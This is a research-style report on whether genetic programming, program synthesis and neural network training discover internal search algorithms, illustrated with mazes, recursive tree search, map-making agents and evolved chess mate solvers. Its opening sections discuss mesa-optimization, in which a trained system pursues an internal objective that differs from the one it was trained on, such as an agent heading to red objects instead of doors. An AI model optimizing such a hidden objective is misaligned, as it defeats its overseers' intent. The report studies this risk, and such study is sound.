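# Do program search methods discover general-purpose search algorithms?

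## The question, and how to tell a search algorithm from a heuristic

Program search is any automatic procedure that looks through a space of computer programs for one that scores well on a task. Genetic programming does this by breeding programs, program synthesis often by listing them from the smallest up, and neural network training by adjusting many numerical weights. People specify the task and the score, and the procedure finds the program. The result may be a heuristic, a rule that maps a situation straight to an action or a score. It may also be a search algorithm, a program that generates several candidate answers or plans when it runs, compares them by some criterion and returns the best. The questions here are how often program search finds a search algorithm, and how much of that algorithm the researchers had built in beforehand.

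People who work on AI safety care about the answer because a search algorithm inside a trained system needs an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that programmers write the score used in training, but nobody writes the objective the trained system uses internally, which is whatever happened to work during training. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the red-seeking agent will navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

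Hubinger and colleagues' other example is biological evolution, which selects roughly for reproductive success. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Human brains run goal-directed optimization, and people use it for ends that evolution never selected for, as when they decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

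### Three ways of searching for a program

*Genetic Programming* (McDermott and O'Reilly, 2012) notes that Alan Turing was writing about "genetical or evolutionary search" as early as 1948, but credits the modern field of genetic programming to John Koza, whose book on it appeared in 1992. In Koza's standard form, each program is an expression tree whose leaves hold inputs and constants and whose internal nodes hold operations such as addition. The researchers choose which leaves and operations the trees may contain, and these building blocks are called primitives.

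*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) gives an example run small enough to check by hand. The run searches for an expression that equals x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The primitives are x, random constants between −5 and 5, and the four arithmetic operations, with division modified so that dividing by zero doesn't cause an error. The system scores each program by running it at 21 evenly spaced values of x and adding up the absolute errors, so lower scores are better.

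The run starts with four random trees, equivalent to x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2, and x. Their errors are 7.7, 11.0, 17.98 and 28.7. The system then builds the next generation, favoring the better programs as parents without always picking them:

- It copies x + 1 across unchanged.
- Mutation deletes a random piece of a tree and grows a new random piece in its place. Here it turns the constant 2 into x divided by x, which is 1, and the error drops from 17.98 to 11.0.
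- Crossover copies a random piece of one parent into a random spot in another. The first attempt yields plain x, which is no use.
- The second crossover takes x·x + 1 and replaces one of the x's with the whole of x + 1. That gives x(x + 1) + 1, which is x² + x + 1. The error is zero and the run ends.

For real runs, Poli and colleagues recommend populations of at least 500 and usually ten to fifty generations, and even then an exact answer isn't guaranteed. But the toy run shows two things that matter for the rest of this report. First, the score depends only on what a program outputs, so the process doesn't reward a program for how it works. Second, the primitives limit which programs can appear. Poli and colleagues note that a similar set, with x, a few constants and the four arithmetic operations, cannot express the exponential function exactly. It cannot express a loop either, because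 the computer evaluates each node of such a tree once and stops. If another run produces a program that loops, someone supplied a looping operation or parts from which a loop can arise.

Enumerative program synthesis searches for programs without breeding them. A few input-output examples usually define the task. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes the simplest method, which starts with the smallest expressions in the language and combines them in every way the grammar allows. It runs all the expressions on the example inputs and, where several give identical outputs, keeps only one. If none of the remaining expressions matches all the examples, it combines them again. The method needs no special rule to avoid sorting a list twice, because "sort the sorted list" gives the same outputs as "sort the list" and is dropped as a duplicate. Dropping an expression also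 removes all the larger expressions that would have contained it.

For the examples (4, 5) → 4, (12, 14) → 12, (13, 10) → 10 and (5, 1) → 1, the one-word program "first" fits half and "second" fits the other half. A refinement of the basic method searches for a condition that separates the two halves, which gives the program "if first < second, return first, otherwise return second". Without the refinement, the enumeration would have to try a fairly large set of expressions before reaching the right one. Solar-Lezama reports that even with aggressive pruning, the basic method hardly scales beyond a handful of terms.

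The method is weakest on recursion, which lets a short program handle inputs of any length. The pruning assumes that two expressions that agree on the examples can be swapped wherever they occur. This fails for a recursive call, because its value depends on the whole program around it. One remedy is to have the user supply an example for every recursive call. Someone who wants a list-reversing program and gives the answer for [1, 2, 3] must then also give the answer for [2, 3].

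Chaudhuri (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, treats genetic programming and bottom-up enumeration as closely related because both keep a pool of candidate programs. Genetic programming updates the pool by mutation and crossover, while bottom-up enumeration composes small programs into larger ones. The simplest hybrid systems he surveys use methods like these to search for a program's structure, then set its numerical parameters by gradient descent.

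In ordinary neural network training, researchers fix the network's structure at the start, so gradient descent is the only method needed. A network is a long arrangement of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, with adjustable numbers called weights throughout. Training runs the network on some examples, measures the error, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce it, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats these steps many thousands of times or more, without a population or anything that looks like code.

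Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that training a neural network is probably a search through programs. He compares the network's architecture to a chip made as a generic grid of logic, and its weights to the configuration that turns the grid into a particular circuit. His clearest example is a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At first it memorizes the pairs it trains on and does no better than chance on the others. Much later, when its training error can barely fall any further, it starts getting the unseen pairs right. Researchers who analyzed the network found that it had replaced its memorized answers with an algorithm that places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. Furman presents the general claim as a hypothesis and concedes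 that such clear cases are very rare.

Genetic programming and gradient descent improve on what they already have, so they need a series of intermediate programs that score better and better. Hubinger and colleagues call the difficulty of arriving at a given program its reachability. The quadratic was easy to reach because x + 1 and x² + 1 were each partly right. But half of a path-finding algorithm may find no paths at all, and then it scores no better than nonsense. Enumeration would still find the complete algorithm if it was short enough, because it tries programs in order of size, regardless of how well their fragments score.

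### What makes a program an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Behavior alone therefore doesn't determine whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing by considering possible designs and picking that one. Hubinger and colleagues say most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, because training has optimized them for low error but they generally don't optimize anything themselves.

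The base optimizer is the outer process, such as evolution or gradient descent, that selects a program. If the selected program is itself an optimizer, it is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, below instead of above). For a neural network, the term means that the network as a whole carries out some optimization process, not that it contains a smaller agent.

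Mesa-optimization is easy to confuse with meta-optimization. In meta-optimization, the task is to find a better way of training models, and the search returns one, such as a formula for updating weights. The machine learning literature often calls that result a "learned optimizer" too, but "learned update rule" is less ambiguous. In mesa-optimization, the task is something else, such as getting through a maze or winning a game, and an inner search appears because it helps. A meta-optimization result shows that program search can find optimizers when that is the goal, but it tells us much less about whether they arise when the task is something else.

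The definition depends heavily on the word "search", and people in the field disagree about what it means. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (John Wentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. For Wentworth, the key property is that one can retarget it. For example, A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, accepts any start and end point, so the same code can look for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle or handle the smaller problem of getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

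*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) uses "search" more narrowly, for a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is, so A* qualifies but a thermostat doesn't. Vendrov takes the idea from *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), which distinguishes selection, which can try many options and keep one, from control, which has only one attempt and must steer as it goes. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but if it steers by formula, it never compares plans and so falls outside the definition that Hubinger and colleagues chose. Demski doubts that excluding such systems was obviously right. A chess program does both selection and control, because it steers a real game by comparing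 many possible moves internally.

The two definitions of search classify some real cases differently. Gauss-Jordan elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, works on an enormous range of problems and never considers a wrong answer. Vendrov thinks it would be strange to call that search, and objects that Wentworth's definition includes it. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store mostly reasons about constraints, such as when they have a gap in their calendar and whether the frozen food will melt, and may look at only a few complete plans. Wentworth considers this a central example of general-purpose search, while Vendrov says that human problem-solving in general is not very search-like. I see no way to settle this by arguing about the word, and there is little need to, because comparing candidates and accepting many goals are different properties, and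 a program can have either without the other.

### Four programs for one maze

For example, suppose a program search is looking for a program that gets from the entrance of a maze to its exit, and it scores candidates on one training maze.

The search might return a stored route: right, right, up, left, and so on. This route solves the training maze but wouldn't generally work on others.

A program search on mazes might return a wall-following rule, which follows the right-hand wall until it reaches an exit. If the entrance and exit are both on the outer wall, the rule works on mazes of any size, though the route may be very long. Each step is a heuristic, since the program checks the walls next to it and moves without comparing alternatives. If the goal is in the middle of the maze, beside a wall that does not connect to the outer one, the program can circle forever without reaching it.

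It might instead return breadth-first search, which marks every open square one step from the start, then every unmarked square two steps away, then three, and records the square from which it reached each one. When it reaches the exit, tracing these records backwards gives a shortest route. The program keeps track of many partial routes at once and tests each against the same criterion.

The last possibility is a planner that takes the goal as an input. It can use A*, which Wentworth also explains with a maze. The planner estimates the distance to the goal as a straight line, ignoring the walls, and first explores the directions where that line is short. The user can change the start, the goal or the map. A sufficiently general planner would also accept a goal such as "fetch the key, then leave", or a road network in place of the maze.

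| Program | Compares candidates when it runs | Effort grows with the maze | Accepts other goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | No | No | No |
| Wall-following rule | No | Yes, by looping | No |
| Breadth-first search, exit written into the code | Yes | Yes, by looping | Only if someone edits the code |
| Planner with the goal as an input | Yes | Yes, by looping | Yes |

If the score counts only reaching the exit, all four programs get full marks on the training maze, so a good score gives almost no evidence about which of them the search has found. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a preference for short programs could favor a path-finder even with a single training maze, because a long enough list of turns takes more space to write down than a general method. Researchers disagree about whether real training has a strong enough preference for short programs.

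The columns of that table give three questions to ask about any reported case. Another question, which has to be asked first, is where the program's parts came from.

1. **What did the researchers supply, as primitives or as a fixed skeleton?** The skeleton is the part of the program that the researchers wrote and the search could not change. The strongest chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss do search, but engineers wrote the tree search and training supplied only the heuristics that guide it. TreeQN, a game-playing network they also mention, plans by tree search because its designers built that in. Both fit the definition of an optimizer, and neither is evidence that training discovers search.

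2. **Does the program compare candidates at run time?** Answering this takes a look inside, and the candidates may not be complete plans. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay on how one might detect search in trained networks, warns that a network could be searching over constraints or subproblems instead. Failing to find candidate plans in a network is therefore weak evidence that it does not search. Finding scores attached to possible outputs is weak evidence that it does. The modular addition network scores all 113 possible answers, but by then it has already computed the sum as an angle, and the scoring just reads it off.

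3. **Does its effort scale with the instance, through loops or recursion?** A program that always compares exactly four moves does search, in a small way, but it is not a general procedure. The wall-follower is one for its class of mazes, and it never searches.

4. **Does it accept different goals or domains?** This is what separates Wentworth's general-purpose search from a search that can only ever look for one thing.

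Hubinger and colleagues say they deliberately chose theoretical considerations over concrete examples, partly because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Producing it in a system of the time would probably have required an artificial setup. They add that it would have been hard to tell whether the resulting system was a mesa-optimizer, because researchers could learn little from the inside of a neural network and "optimizer" had no precise general definition.

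Older program-search experiments mostly avoid the difficulty of interpreting neural networks. An evolved program is code, often short, so anyone can print it out and check whether it loops or compares alternatives. That makes these experiments worth reviewing, even though most have nothing to do with neural networks. Artificial setups are still a concern, because many of the experiments supplied the search with a convenient set of parts, sometimes including a loop or a simulator. How much of the result to credit to the search depends on the details of each experiment.

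## Recursive tree search and map-based planning in the genetic programming of the 1990s

Scott Brave's *Evolution of Planning* (1994), a term project for an artificial life course at Stanford, was an early attempt to evolve a search program. It applied recursion to planning, and Brave published a fuller version as a book chapter on tree search in 1996. Hauptman and Sipper (2007), in *Evolution of an Efficient Search Algorithm for the Mate-In-N Problem in Chess*, describe Brave's problem as finding a goal node among the leaves of a full binary tree of a given depth. In such a tree, every node above the bottom row has two branches, and the nodes in the bottom row are the leaves. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 3 has 8 and a tree of depth 10 has 1,024.

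### Three versions of genetic programming on one problem

*Evolving Recursive Programs using Non-recursive Scaffolding* (Moraglio, Otero and colleagues, 2012) summarizes three versions of genetic programming that Brave tried on this problem. In the basic version, programs had no subroutines. In the second, they had subroutines that evolved along with the main program. In the third, they had two subroutines, each of which could call itself because Brave included the subroutine's own name among the primitives used to build it.

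The versions differ in how long a program must be to search the whole tree. Without subroutines or loops, a program needs separate code for every part of the tree, so its length roughly doubles with each extra level. A subroutine that searches a small subtree shortens the program because the main program can call it from several places, but the program still reaches only a fixed depth. A subroutine that calls itself can stay the same short length whatever the tree's depth. It checks for the goal at a leaf, and anywhere else it calls itself on the left branch and then the right.

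The recursive version succeeded most often and required the least computational effort, which is the number of programs a system must process to be nearly sure of finding a solution. Hauptman and Sipper add that Brave found this version scaled well, but they object that he tested it on toy problems that he had specially tailored.

The winning version had a lot of help, because Brave decided that it would have two subroutines and that they could call themselves. The other two versions could not have evolved this structure. Evolution still had to find where to put the call and which instructions to put around it. But given a self-call and a way to move to each of a node's two children, a complete tree search takes only a few more instructions.

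A recursive solution to this problem searches when it runs, unlike the wall-following rule in the maze example. It tests one leaf after another, and because a leaf either is the goal or isn't, it never has to decide which of two leaves is better. The work it does grows with the size of the tree, so it is also a general procedure for trees of this kind. It is not general-purpose search, because it looks for only one sort of goal.

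### Why small changes usually ruin a recursive program

Brave explained why tree search is a favorable case for evolving recursive programs. Recursion usually causes two problems in genetic programming. Programs may call themselves forever, and a small change can alter a program's behavior so much that its score is a poor guide to how close it is to a solution. In tree search, the depth of the tree can limit recursive calls, so no program runs forever. And if different parts of a program search different parts of the tree, a change to one part leaves the rest of the search intact.

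The argument about small changes is weaker for a program that reuses one subroutine at every level. Suppose a mutation deletes the subroutine's call for the right branch. The program now turns left at every node and checks a single leaf, so in a tree of depth 3 it finds the goal in one position out of eight. If the main program calls the subroutine once for each half of the tree and the mutation deletes one of those calls instead, the program still finds the goal in four positions. In both cases the damaged program can get some credit if it is scored on several goal positions, so evolution can keep and repair it.

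On many other recursive tasks it would earn none. Moraglio and colleagues illustrate this with a function that reverses a list:

```
reverse(list):
    if the list is empty, return it
    otherwise, reverse everything after the first item,
    then add the first item at the end
```

To reverse [1, 2, 3], the function calls itself on [2, 3], then on [3], and then on the empty list, which it returns unchanged. The earlier calls then return [3], [3, 2] and finally [3, 2, 1].

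If a mutation deletes the check for an empty list, called the base case, the function keeps calling itself on shorter and shorter lists until it tries to take the first item of an empty list, which causes an error. This happens on every input, because every list eventually shrinks to the empty list, so a single mutation lowers the program's score from the best possible to the worst. The function is also hard to evolve in the first place, because a program with a perfect recursive call but no base case scores as badly as nonsense.

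Moraglio and colleagues address this problem by answering the recursive calls from the training cases. They train on lists of every length from 0 to 5, so they already have the right answer for any shorter list on which a candidate program calls itself. During evolution, the system supplies that answer instead of running the candidate again. It penalizes calls on lists as long as the input or longer, since a program could otherwise get the solution by calling itself on its own input. Once evolution finds a program that gets every case right, the system replaces these assisted calls with real recursive calls. The program can then handle lists of any length, whereas the assisted version can handle lists at most one item longer than the longest training list.

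With assisted calls, the program that lacks a base case fails only on the empty list and gets five of the six training cases right. Another program might have the base case but move the first item to the end without reversing the rest. It gets three cases right, the lists of length 0, 1 and 2. Both programs score well enough to have a chance of becoming parents, and crossover can combine the correct part of each. Assisted calls require a training set with no gaps from the base case upward, as does the similar remedy in enumerative synthesis.

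Moraglio and colleagues tested this on list reversal and on inserting a number into a sorted list, which needs two stopping conditions instead of one. They ran each setting 100 times, with 500 programs and up to 200 generations per run. A run succeeded only if its program also worked on lists longer than any in training, up to 20 items for reversal and 10 for insertion.

| Task | How programs varied | Successes with ordinary recursion | Successes with assisted calls |
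|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Crossover only | 0 | 5 |
| Reversal | Mutation only | 89 | 65 |
| Reversal | 80% mutation, 20% crossover | 71 | 100 |
| Insertion | Crossover only | 0 | 1 |
| Insertion | Mutation only | 7 | 32 |
| Insertion | 80% mutation, 20% crossover | 25 | 69 |

These figures support the explanation, but they also show that search can sometimes find a fragile program. With mutation alone, ordinary recursion solved list reversal in 89 runs out of 100, more often than the assisted version. The correct program contains only about ten symbols, so a single mutation can produce the base case and the recursive call together. Insertion needs a slightly longer program, and the same setting solved it only 7 times.

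Computational effort roughly indicates how much luck was involved. If a run has probability *P* of succeeding by a certain generation, then about ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *P*) separate runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. The effort is this number of runs times the number of programs in each run, and researchers report its lowest value over all possible stopping points. For reversal with mutation and assisted calls, the minimum was 169,500 programs, at generation 2. A run that stops there covers three generations of 500 programs, counting the initial population, so the minimum amounts to 113 very short runs. The most efficient approach was to keep starting again, which is close to guessing. When Moraglio and colleagues added crossover, the minimum fell to 49,000 programs, which is a single run of 98 generations, so gradual improvement contributed much more in that setting.

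### A list search that would not evolve

Whigham and McKay had reported a failure in 1995 on a task that looks similar to Brave's. They wanted a recursive function that determines whether a given item is in a given list. As in Brave's third version, a candidate program could call itself. Moraglio and colleagues report that genetic programming could not find a recursive solution.

Whigham and McKay's explanation was that partial solutions did not lead toward the full one. A program that checks only the first item passes some test cases. Checking the second item as well, then the third, can improve it, but this adds special cases rather than recursion. A program that calls itself but never stops gets no credit for the call, even if it needs only a stopping condition to be correct. Selection therefore tends to remove the recursive call, which the final program needs.

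Finding an item in a list and finding a goal in a tree are both exhaustive searches, and a person would write similar code for them. The two experiments used different systems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the difficulty of evolving a search program depends less on how complicated the finished program is than on whether partial versions receive any fitness credit. The tree provided a stopping point in Brave's problem, whereas in Whigham and McKay's, evolution had to produce the stopping condition and the recursive call together.

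Later work is more hopeful. *Recursion in tree-based genetic programming* (Agapitos, O'Neill and colleagues, 2017) confirms that small changes to recursive programs can greatly change what they do. But it finds that evolving a correct one is not a needle-in-a-haystack problem, because some of the programs close to it halt and get middling scores. Evolution also beat random search, and mutation worked better than the other ways of varying programs. Agapitos and colleagues note that recursion cannot return to a population once the programs containing it have died out. That is true if crossover is the only source of variation, but mutation can grow a new recursive call, which is probably one reason it worked better.

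Other researchers avoided the difficulty by supplying more of the recursion themselves. Koza had already evolved a program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. His system gave the inputs in ascending order, stored each result in a table and provided an operation for looking up earlier results, so the evolved program could reproduce the sequence without calling itself. Koza and colleagues later divided recursion into four branches, for the condition, the body, the update and the final value, and evolved the contents of each. Yu and Clack supplied an operation called *foldr*, which works through a list from right to left, applying whatever function evolution provides. This rules out endless recursion but limits the problems the system can solve. These results are weaker evidence than Brave's that evolution can discover recursion, because the researchers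 supplied the part that repeats.

### Agents that draw their own maps

The planner in the maze example received its map as an input. David Andre (1994), in *Evolution of Mapmaking Ability*, tried to evolve agents that make their own map and use it to collect gold in a simulated world. At the time, most evolved programs were reactive, meaning they responded to their current inputs and stored very little.

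Langdon and Qureshi's survey *Genetic Programming – Computers using "Natural Selection" to generate programs* describes Andre's agents. Each agent consisted of two programs that ran one after the other and shared a memory. The first program could examine the world and store what it found. The second controlled a simulated robot but could not examine the world, so it had to get any information about the gold's location from memory. The agent's score depended only on how well the second program did.

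This arrangement forces the agent to use memory. If one program could both look and act, it could pick up gold whenever it saw some, without remembering anything. Andre's division removed that shortcut but created a problem similar to that of the base case and the recursive call, because neither a good map nor a program that can read it improves the score without the other. The two programs had to evolve a shared code, although the score didn't directly reward the first program.

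The evolved programs managed this, helped by the way Andre had set up the task. They read and wrote memory using operations from earlier work by Astro Teller. In *The Automatic Programming of Agents that Learn Mental Models* (Andre, 1995), which calls the method MAPMAKER, Andre says that genetic programming evolved both the programs and the scheme for representing the world. Evolution did determine what the agents wrote in memory and how they interpreted it. But in *The Evolution of Agents that Build Mental Models and Create Simple Plans* (Andre, 1995), the memory already had the same layout as the world, with one cell for each square, and it wrapped around at the edges. An agent therefore did not have to invent the idea of a map, only to put a recognizable mark in the cell that matched a square with gold.

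The same experiments used worlds of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 squares. Andre supplied an operation for incrementing memory and operations for repeating an action, so the agents did not have to discover loops. The second program could have subroutines, unlike the map-making program. Genetic programming did better than random search and produced general solutions from a limited number of test cases.

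If any square may or may not hold gold, a 2 by 2 world has 16 possible arrangements, a 4 by 4 world has 65,536, and an 8 by 8 world has about 18 billion billion. An agent could conceivably store a separate response for each arrangement in the smallest world, but not in the largest. To work on arrangements it had never met, it needed a general rule for storing information about the world in memory and using that information to act. Andre's agents evidently had such a rule and did not rely only on stored routes.

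### Whether using a map amounts to comparing plans

Andre describes the results as "simple plans", but "plan" can mean either comparing courses of action or just acting on a map. Suppose the second program goes through the squares in a fixed order, reads the matching memory cell at each one, and picks up gold if the cell has a mark. It would use information about places the robot has not reached and behave sensibly in any arrangement of gold, but it would never compare two courses of action. Like the wall-following rule, it would be a heuristic inside a loop, but with a map as its input.

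A program that searched might instead use the map to compare the lengths of several routes past the gold, without walking them, and then follow the shortest. But if the robot has time to visit every square, a fixed sweep collects all the gold, and a route planner only adds complexity. In a world of four squares, a planner could improve hardly anything.

William Langdon, who catalogues the genetic programming literature, notes that Andre's results suggest simple strategies dominate more complex ones. This makes the fixed sweep, or something like it, the more natural reading of "simple plans", though it doesn't prove that no agent ever compared routes. Andre's agents are better evidence for evolved memory than for evolved search. The repeat operations they were given let their effort grow with the number of squares. Their goal was always gold, and the task never required them to accept a different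 one.

Teller's chapter *The Evolution of Mental Models* introduced the memory operations and reported that programs making intelligent use of stored information quickly and permanently displaced purely reactive ones. Simple strategies succeeded in Andre's worlds, but Teller had chosen a simulated robot problem that, according to Langdon and Qureshi, nobody had solved without some form of storage. Evolution favored memory where the task required it, so an experiment that tests for search would similarly need a task on which rules that don't compare alternatives score badly.

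Brave came closer to such a task when he returned to planning in *The Evolution of Memory and Mental Models Using Genetic Programming* (Brave, 1996). He reports that the evolved programs gradually build an internal model of their surroundings and use it to plan a path. He did not design the form of this model in advance.

Finding a path generally gives a program more reason to compare alternatives than collecting gold square by square does, because a route that starts in the right direction may turn out to be blocked. But a program can still get a long way with a rule such as "head for the goal, and go around any obstacle on the map". One could test whether an agent searches by giving it a complete map on which the direct way leads into a dead end and the only open route begins by moving away from the goal. An agent that compares routes on its map would set off the right way at once, whereas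 an agent following the simple rule would first enter the dead end. One would still have to read the evolved program, because a more elaborate rule could also produce the correct first move.

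## Chess mate solvers and other search algorithms evolved from supplied parts

In 2005, Ami Hauptman and Moshe Sipper evolved programs that played chess endgames well enough to compete with Crafty, a chess engine of grandmaster strength. The programs examined each position thoroughly but typically looked only one move ahead, and they sometimes missed easy checkmates. Looking further ahead would have been too slow, because the programs took so long to examine each position. In their 2007 paper, Hauptman and Sipper therefore tried to evolve the search itself, on a task where a player who doesn't look ahead does badly.

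### Finding a forced checkmate

A player gives check by attacking the opponent's king, and it is checkmate if the opponent has no legal move to escape. In a mate-in-N problem, the solver must find a first move after which the player can give checkmate by move N, whatever the opponent does. N counts only the player's own moves, so a mate in 3 takes three moves by the player and two replies by the opponent.

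An exhaustive procedure can solve any such problem, given enough time:

```
forced mate in N?
    for each of the player's legal moves:
        if the move gives checkmate, answer yes
        if N > 1, the opponent can reply, and every reply
            leaves a forced mate in N − 1, answer yes
    answer no
```

The player needs only one move that works against every reply. The procedure calls itself with a smaller N, so the same few lines handle a mate of any length. Hauptman and Sipper estimate that it would have to search more than 20 billion positions to find a mate in 5. Crafty, which has many ways to skip unpromising moves, searched an average of 1.6 million positions on their mate-in-5 problems.

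### The parts that evolution could use

Hauptman and Sipper took this procedure apart and turned the pieces into primitives. They added many others after consulting strong chess players. These are a few of them:

| Primitive | What it does |
|---|---|
| `MakeBestMove` | Makes every legal move in turn, evaluates the rest of the program after each, and returns the highest value on the player's turn or the lowest on the opponent's |
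| `MakeAnyOrAllMovesSuchThat` | Does much the same, but only follows up moves that meet a condition |
| `IfForAllOpponentMoves` | Checks whether a condition holds after every reply |
| `IsMateInOneOrLess` | Reports whether the opponent is in checkmate or could be next turn |
| `IsCheck` | Reports whether the opponent's king is in check |
| `If3` | Returns one value if a condition is true and another if it is false |

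An evolved program receives a position and returns a score between −1,000 and 1,000 for how likely that position is to lead to mate. A separate module, which Hauptman and Sipper wrote, chooses the move. It makes each legal first move, runs the program on the resulting position and picks the move with the highest score.

A short invented program shows how much the primitives already do. This one solves mates in 2:

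```
MakeBestMove(If3(IsMateInOneOrLess, 1000, 0))
```

The module has just made a first move, so it is the opponent's turn. `MakeBestMove` tries every reply, and after each one `If3` returns 1,000 if the player can now give mate at once and 0 otherwise. On the opponent's turn `MakeBestMove` returns the lowest value, so the first move scores 1,000 only if no reply escapes. For mates in 3, the program needs two more copies of the same primitive:

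```
MakeBestMove(            opponent's first reply: lowest value
  MakeBestMove(          player's second move: highest value
    MakeBestMove(        opponent's second reply: lowest value
      If3(IsMateInOneOrLess, 1000, 0))))
```

This is exhaustive search to a fixed depth. Each `MakeBestMove` already contains the code to loop over the legal moves, make and undo each one, and compare the results, so evolution only has to nest one `MakeBestMove` inside another.

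The program is also slow. If every turn offers 30 legal moves, it visits 30 + 900 + 27,000 + 810,000 positions, or about 838,000, not counting any that `IsMateInOneOrLess` looks at. Suppose a mutation replaces the middle `MakeBestMove` with `MakeAnyOrAllMovesSuchThat` and the condition `IsCheck`, so that the program follows up only second moves that give check. If three of the 30 moves give check and each leaves three legal replies, the last figure falls from 810,000 to 8,100 and the total to about 36,000. But the program then misses any mate in 3 whose second move is not a check.

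That restriction is a heuristic inside a search. With these primitives, the main difficulty is finding restrictions that save a lot of work and rarely exclude the solution.

### Scoring and results

Hauptman and Sipper collected 100 problems, half of them mates in 1 to 3 and half longer ones. They scored each program on a random sample of five problems for each N from 1 to 5. Its fitness was the sum, over these problems, of:

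correctness × 2^N × (positions Crafty examined ÷ positions the program examined)

Correctness was 1 for the right first move. Early in a run, a program also got partial credit for moving the right piece to the wrong square, or for attacking the right square with the wrong piece. The last factor rewarded programs for examining fewer positions, though for short mates it applied only later in a run. A program earned 1 × 32 × 2 = 64 points for solving a mate in 5 with half as many positions as Crafty, and 2 points for solving a mate in 1 with the same number as Crafty. If a program examined more than 1.5 times as many positions as Crafty, the system stopped its search and used whatever score it returned.

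The populations had only 70 to 100 programs, far fewer than the 500 that Poli and colleagues recommend, and ran for 100 to 150 generations. Hauptman and Sipper then tested the top program from each run on new problems, ten for each N. In most of the ten best runs, it solved every problem up to mate in 4, and most of the mates in 5 as well. The best program from more than 20 runs examined the following numbers of positions, averaged over the test problems:

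| Mate in | Crafty | Best evolved program | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | none |
| 2 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 71% |
| 3 | 50,000 | 28,000 | 44% |
| 4 | 138,000 | 55,000 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 850,000 | 47% |

The paper's main result is the 47% reduction in positions searched on the hardest problems. This is impressive because Crafty was already highly refined, but the comparison favors the evolved program in some ways. Crafty is built to play whole games, while the evolved program only looks for mates. The evolved program also got full marks for the right first move, whether or not its search had established that mate was unavoidable. The table counts positions rather than time, so it doesn't show which program was faster.

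The counts suggest that the evolved program searched, rather than just recognizing good first moves by their appearance. The best program examined 600 positions on mates in 1 and 850,000 on mates in 5, which is hard to explain unless it was looking many moves ahead. Taken literally, though, the fitness formula would have encouraged recognition without search. A program that looked only at the 30 positions after the first move and correctly guessed a mate in 5 would get a last factor of more than 50,000, against about 2 for the best evolved program. Perhaps Hauptman and Sipper limited this factor in practice.

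### Whether the entire search algorithm evolved

Hauptman and Sipper write in their paper that evolution acts on the entire search algorithm, "based on building blocks taken from existing methods". They put this more strongly in their entry for a 2007 award for human-competitive results, where they contrast their work with earlier experiments in which people designed the scaffolding and say that "our entire search is subject to evolution".

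They have a point, because evolution determined which moves to follow up, how far to look ahead in each position, and when to rely on chess knowledge instead of looking further. Nothing forced a program to search beyond the first move. The 2005 programs show that a population of chess programs can do quite well with very little look-ahead.

But "entire" is an overstatement. The module that tried every first move and chose the one with the highest score was fixed. The primitives supplied the loops over later moves, and `MakeBestMove` also supplied the rule that the player picks the best move for himself and the opponent picks the worst one for him. The fitness formula rewarded examining fewer positions, and the cut-off stopped the most wasteful searches. Evolution contributed a way of combining these parts that skipped a great many moves without losing the solution.

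The scoring also provided a gradual path to longer searches. A program that matched Crafty's position counts and solved all the sampled mates in 1 and 2 would earn 30 points. Solving the mates in 3 as well would raise that to 70, the mates in 4 to 150, and the mates in 5 to 310. A program that solves short mates is a useful component of one that solves longer mates, and crossover can copy it. Whigham and McKay's list-search task offered no comparable path to recursion.

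Nobody knows which combination of parts produced the saving. Hauptman and Sipper describe their best programs as large and difficult to analyze, so these programs mostly lack the usual advantage of evolved code over a neural network, which is that people can read it. They infer from the efficiency of the search that the chess-specific primitives were important in guiding it. They didn't compare the evolved programs with random programs built from the same primitives, so it is hard to say how much of the saving came from evolution and how much from a very good set of primitives.

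### Evolved heuristics inside a fixed search

Gross, Albrecht and colleagues (2002), in *Evolving Chess Playing Programs*, had left less to evolution. They built their programs around alpha-beta search, a standard way of looking ahead without examining every move. Suppose the search has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that a second move lets the opponent win the player's queen. It can drop the second move without looking at any other replies, because that reply already makes it worse than the first. How much the search can skip depends on the order in which it tries the moves, since finding a good move early lets it drop more of the others.

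Evolution supplied the move ordering, the rule for when to stop looking deeper and the scores for the final positions. According to Hauptman and Sipper, this cut the number of positions to 6% of what plain alpha-beta needed. This is a larger reduction than the 47% measured against Crafty, but Crafty already had many improvements over plain alpha-beta. Hauptman and Sipper object that the general framework was settled in advance and that there was no record of these programs competing successfully against commercial ones.

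In *Evolving Both Search and Strategy for Reversi Players using Genetic Programming*, Benbassat and Sipper also started from alpha-beta. Each player had two evolved functions. One scored the positions at the end of the look-ahead, and the other ranked the moves at each earlier point so that the search could keep only the top few. The researchers set the search depth and the number of moves to keep.

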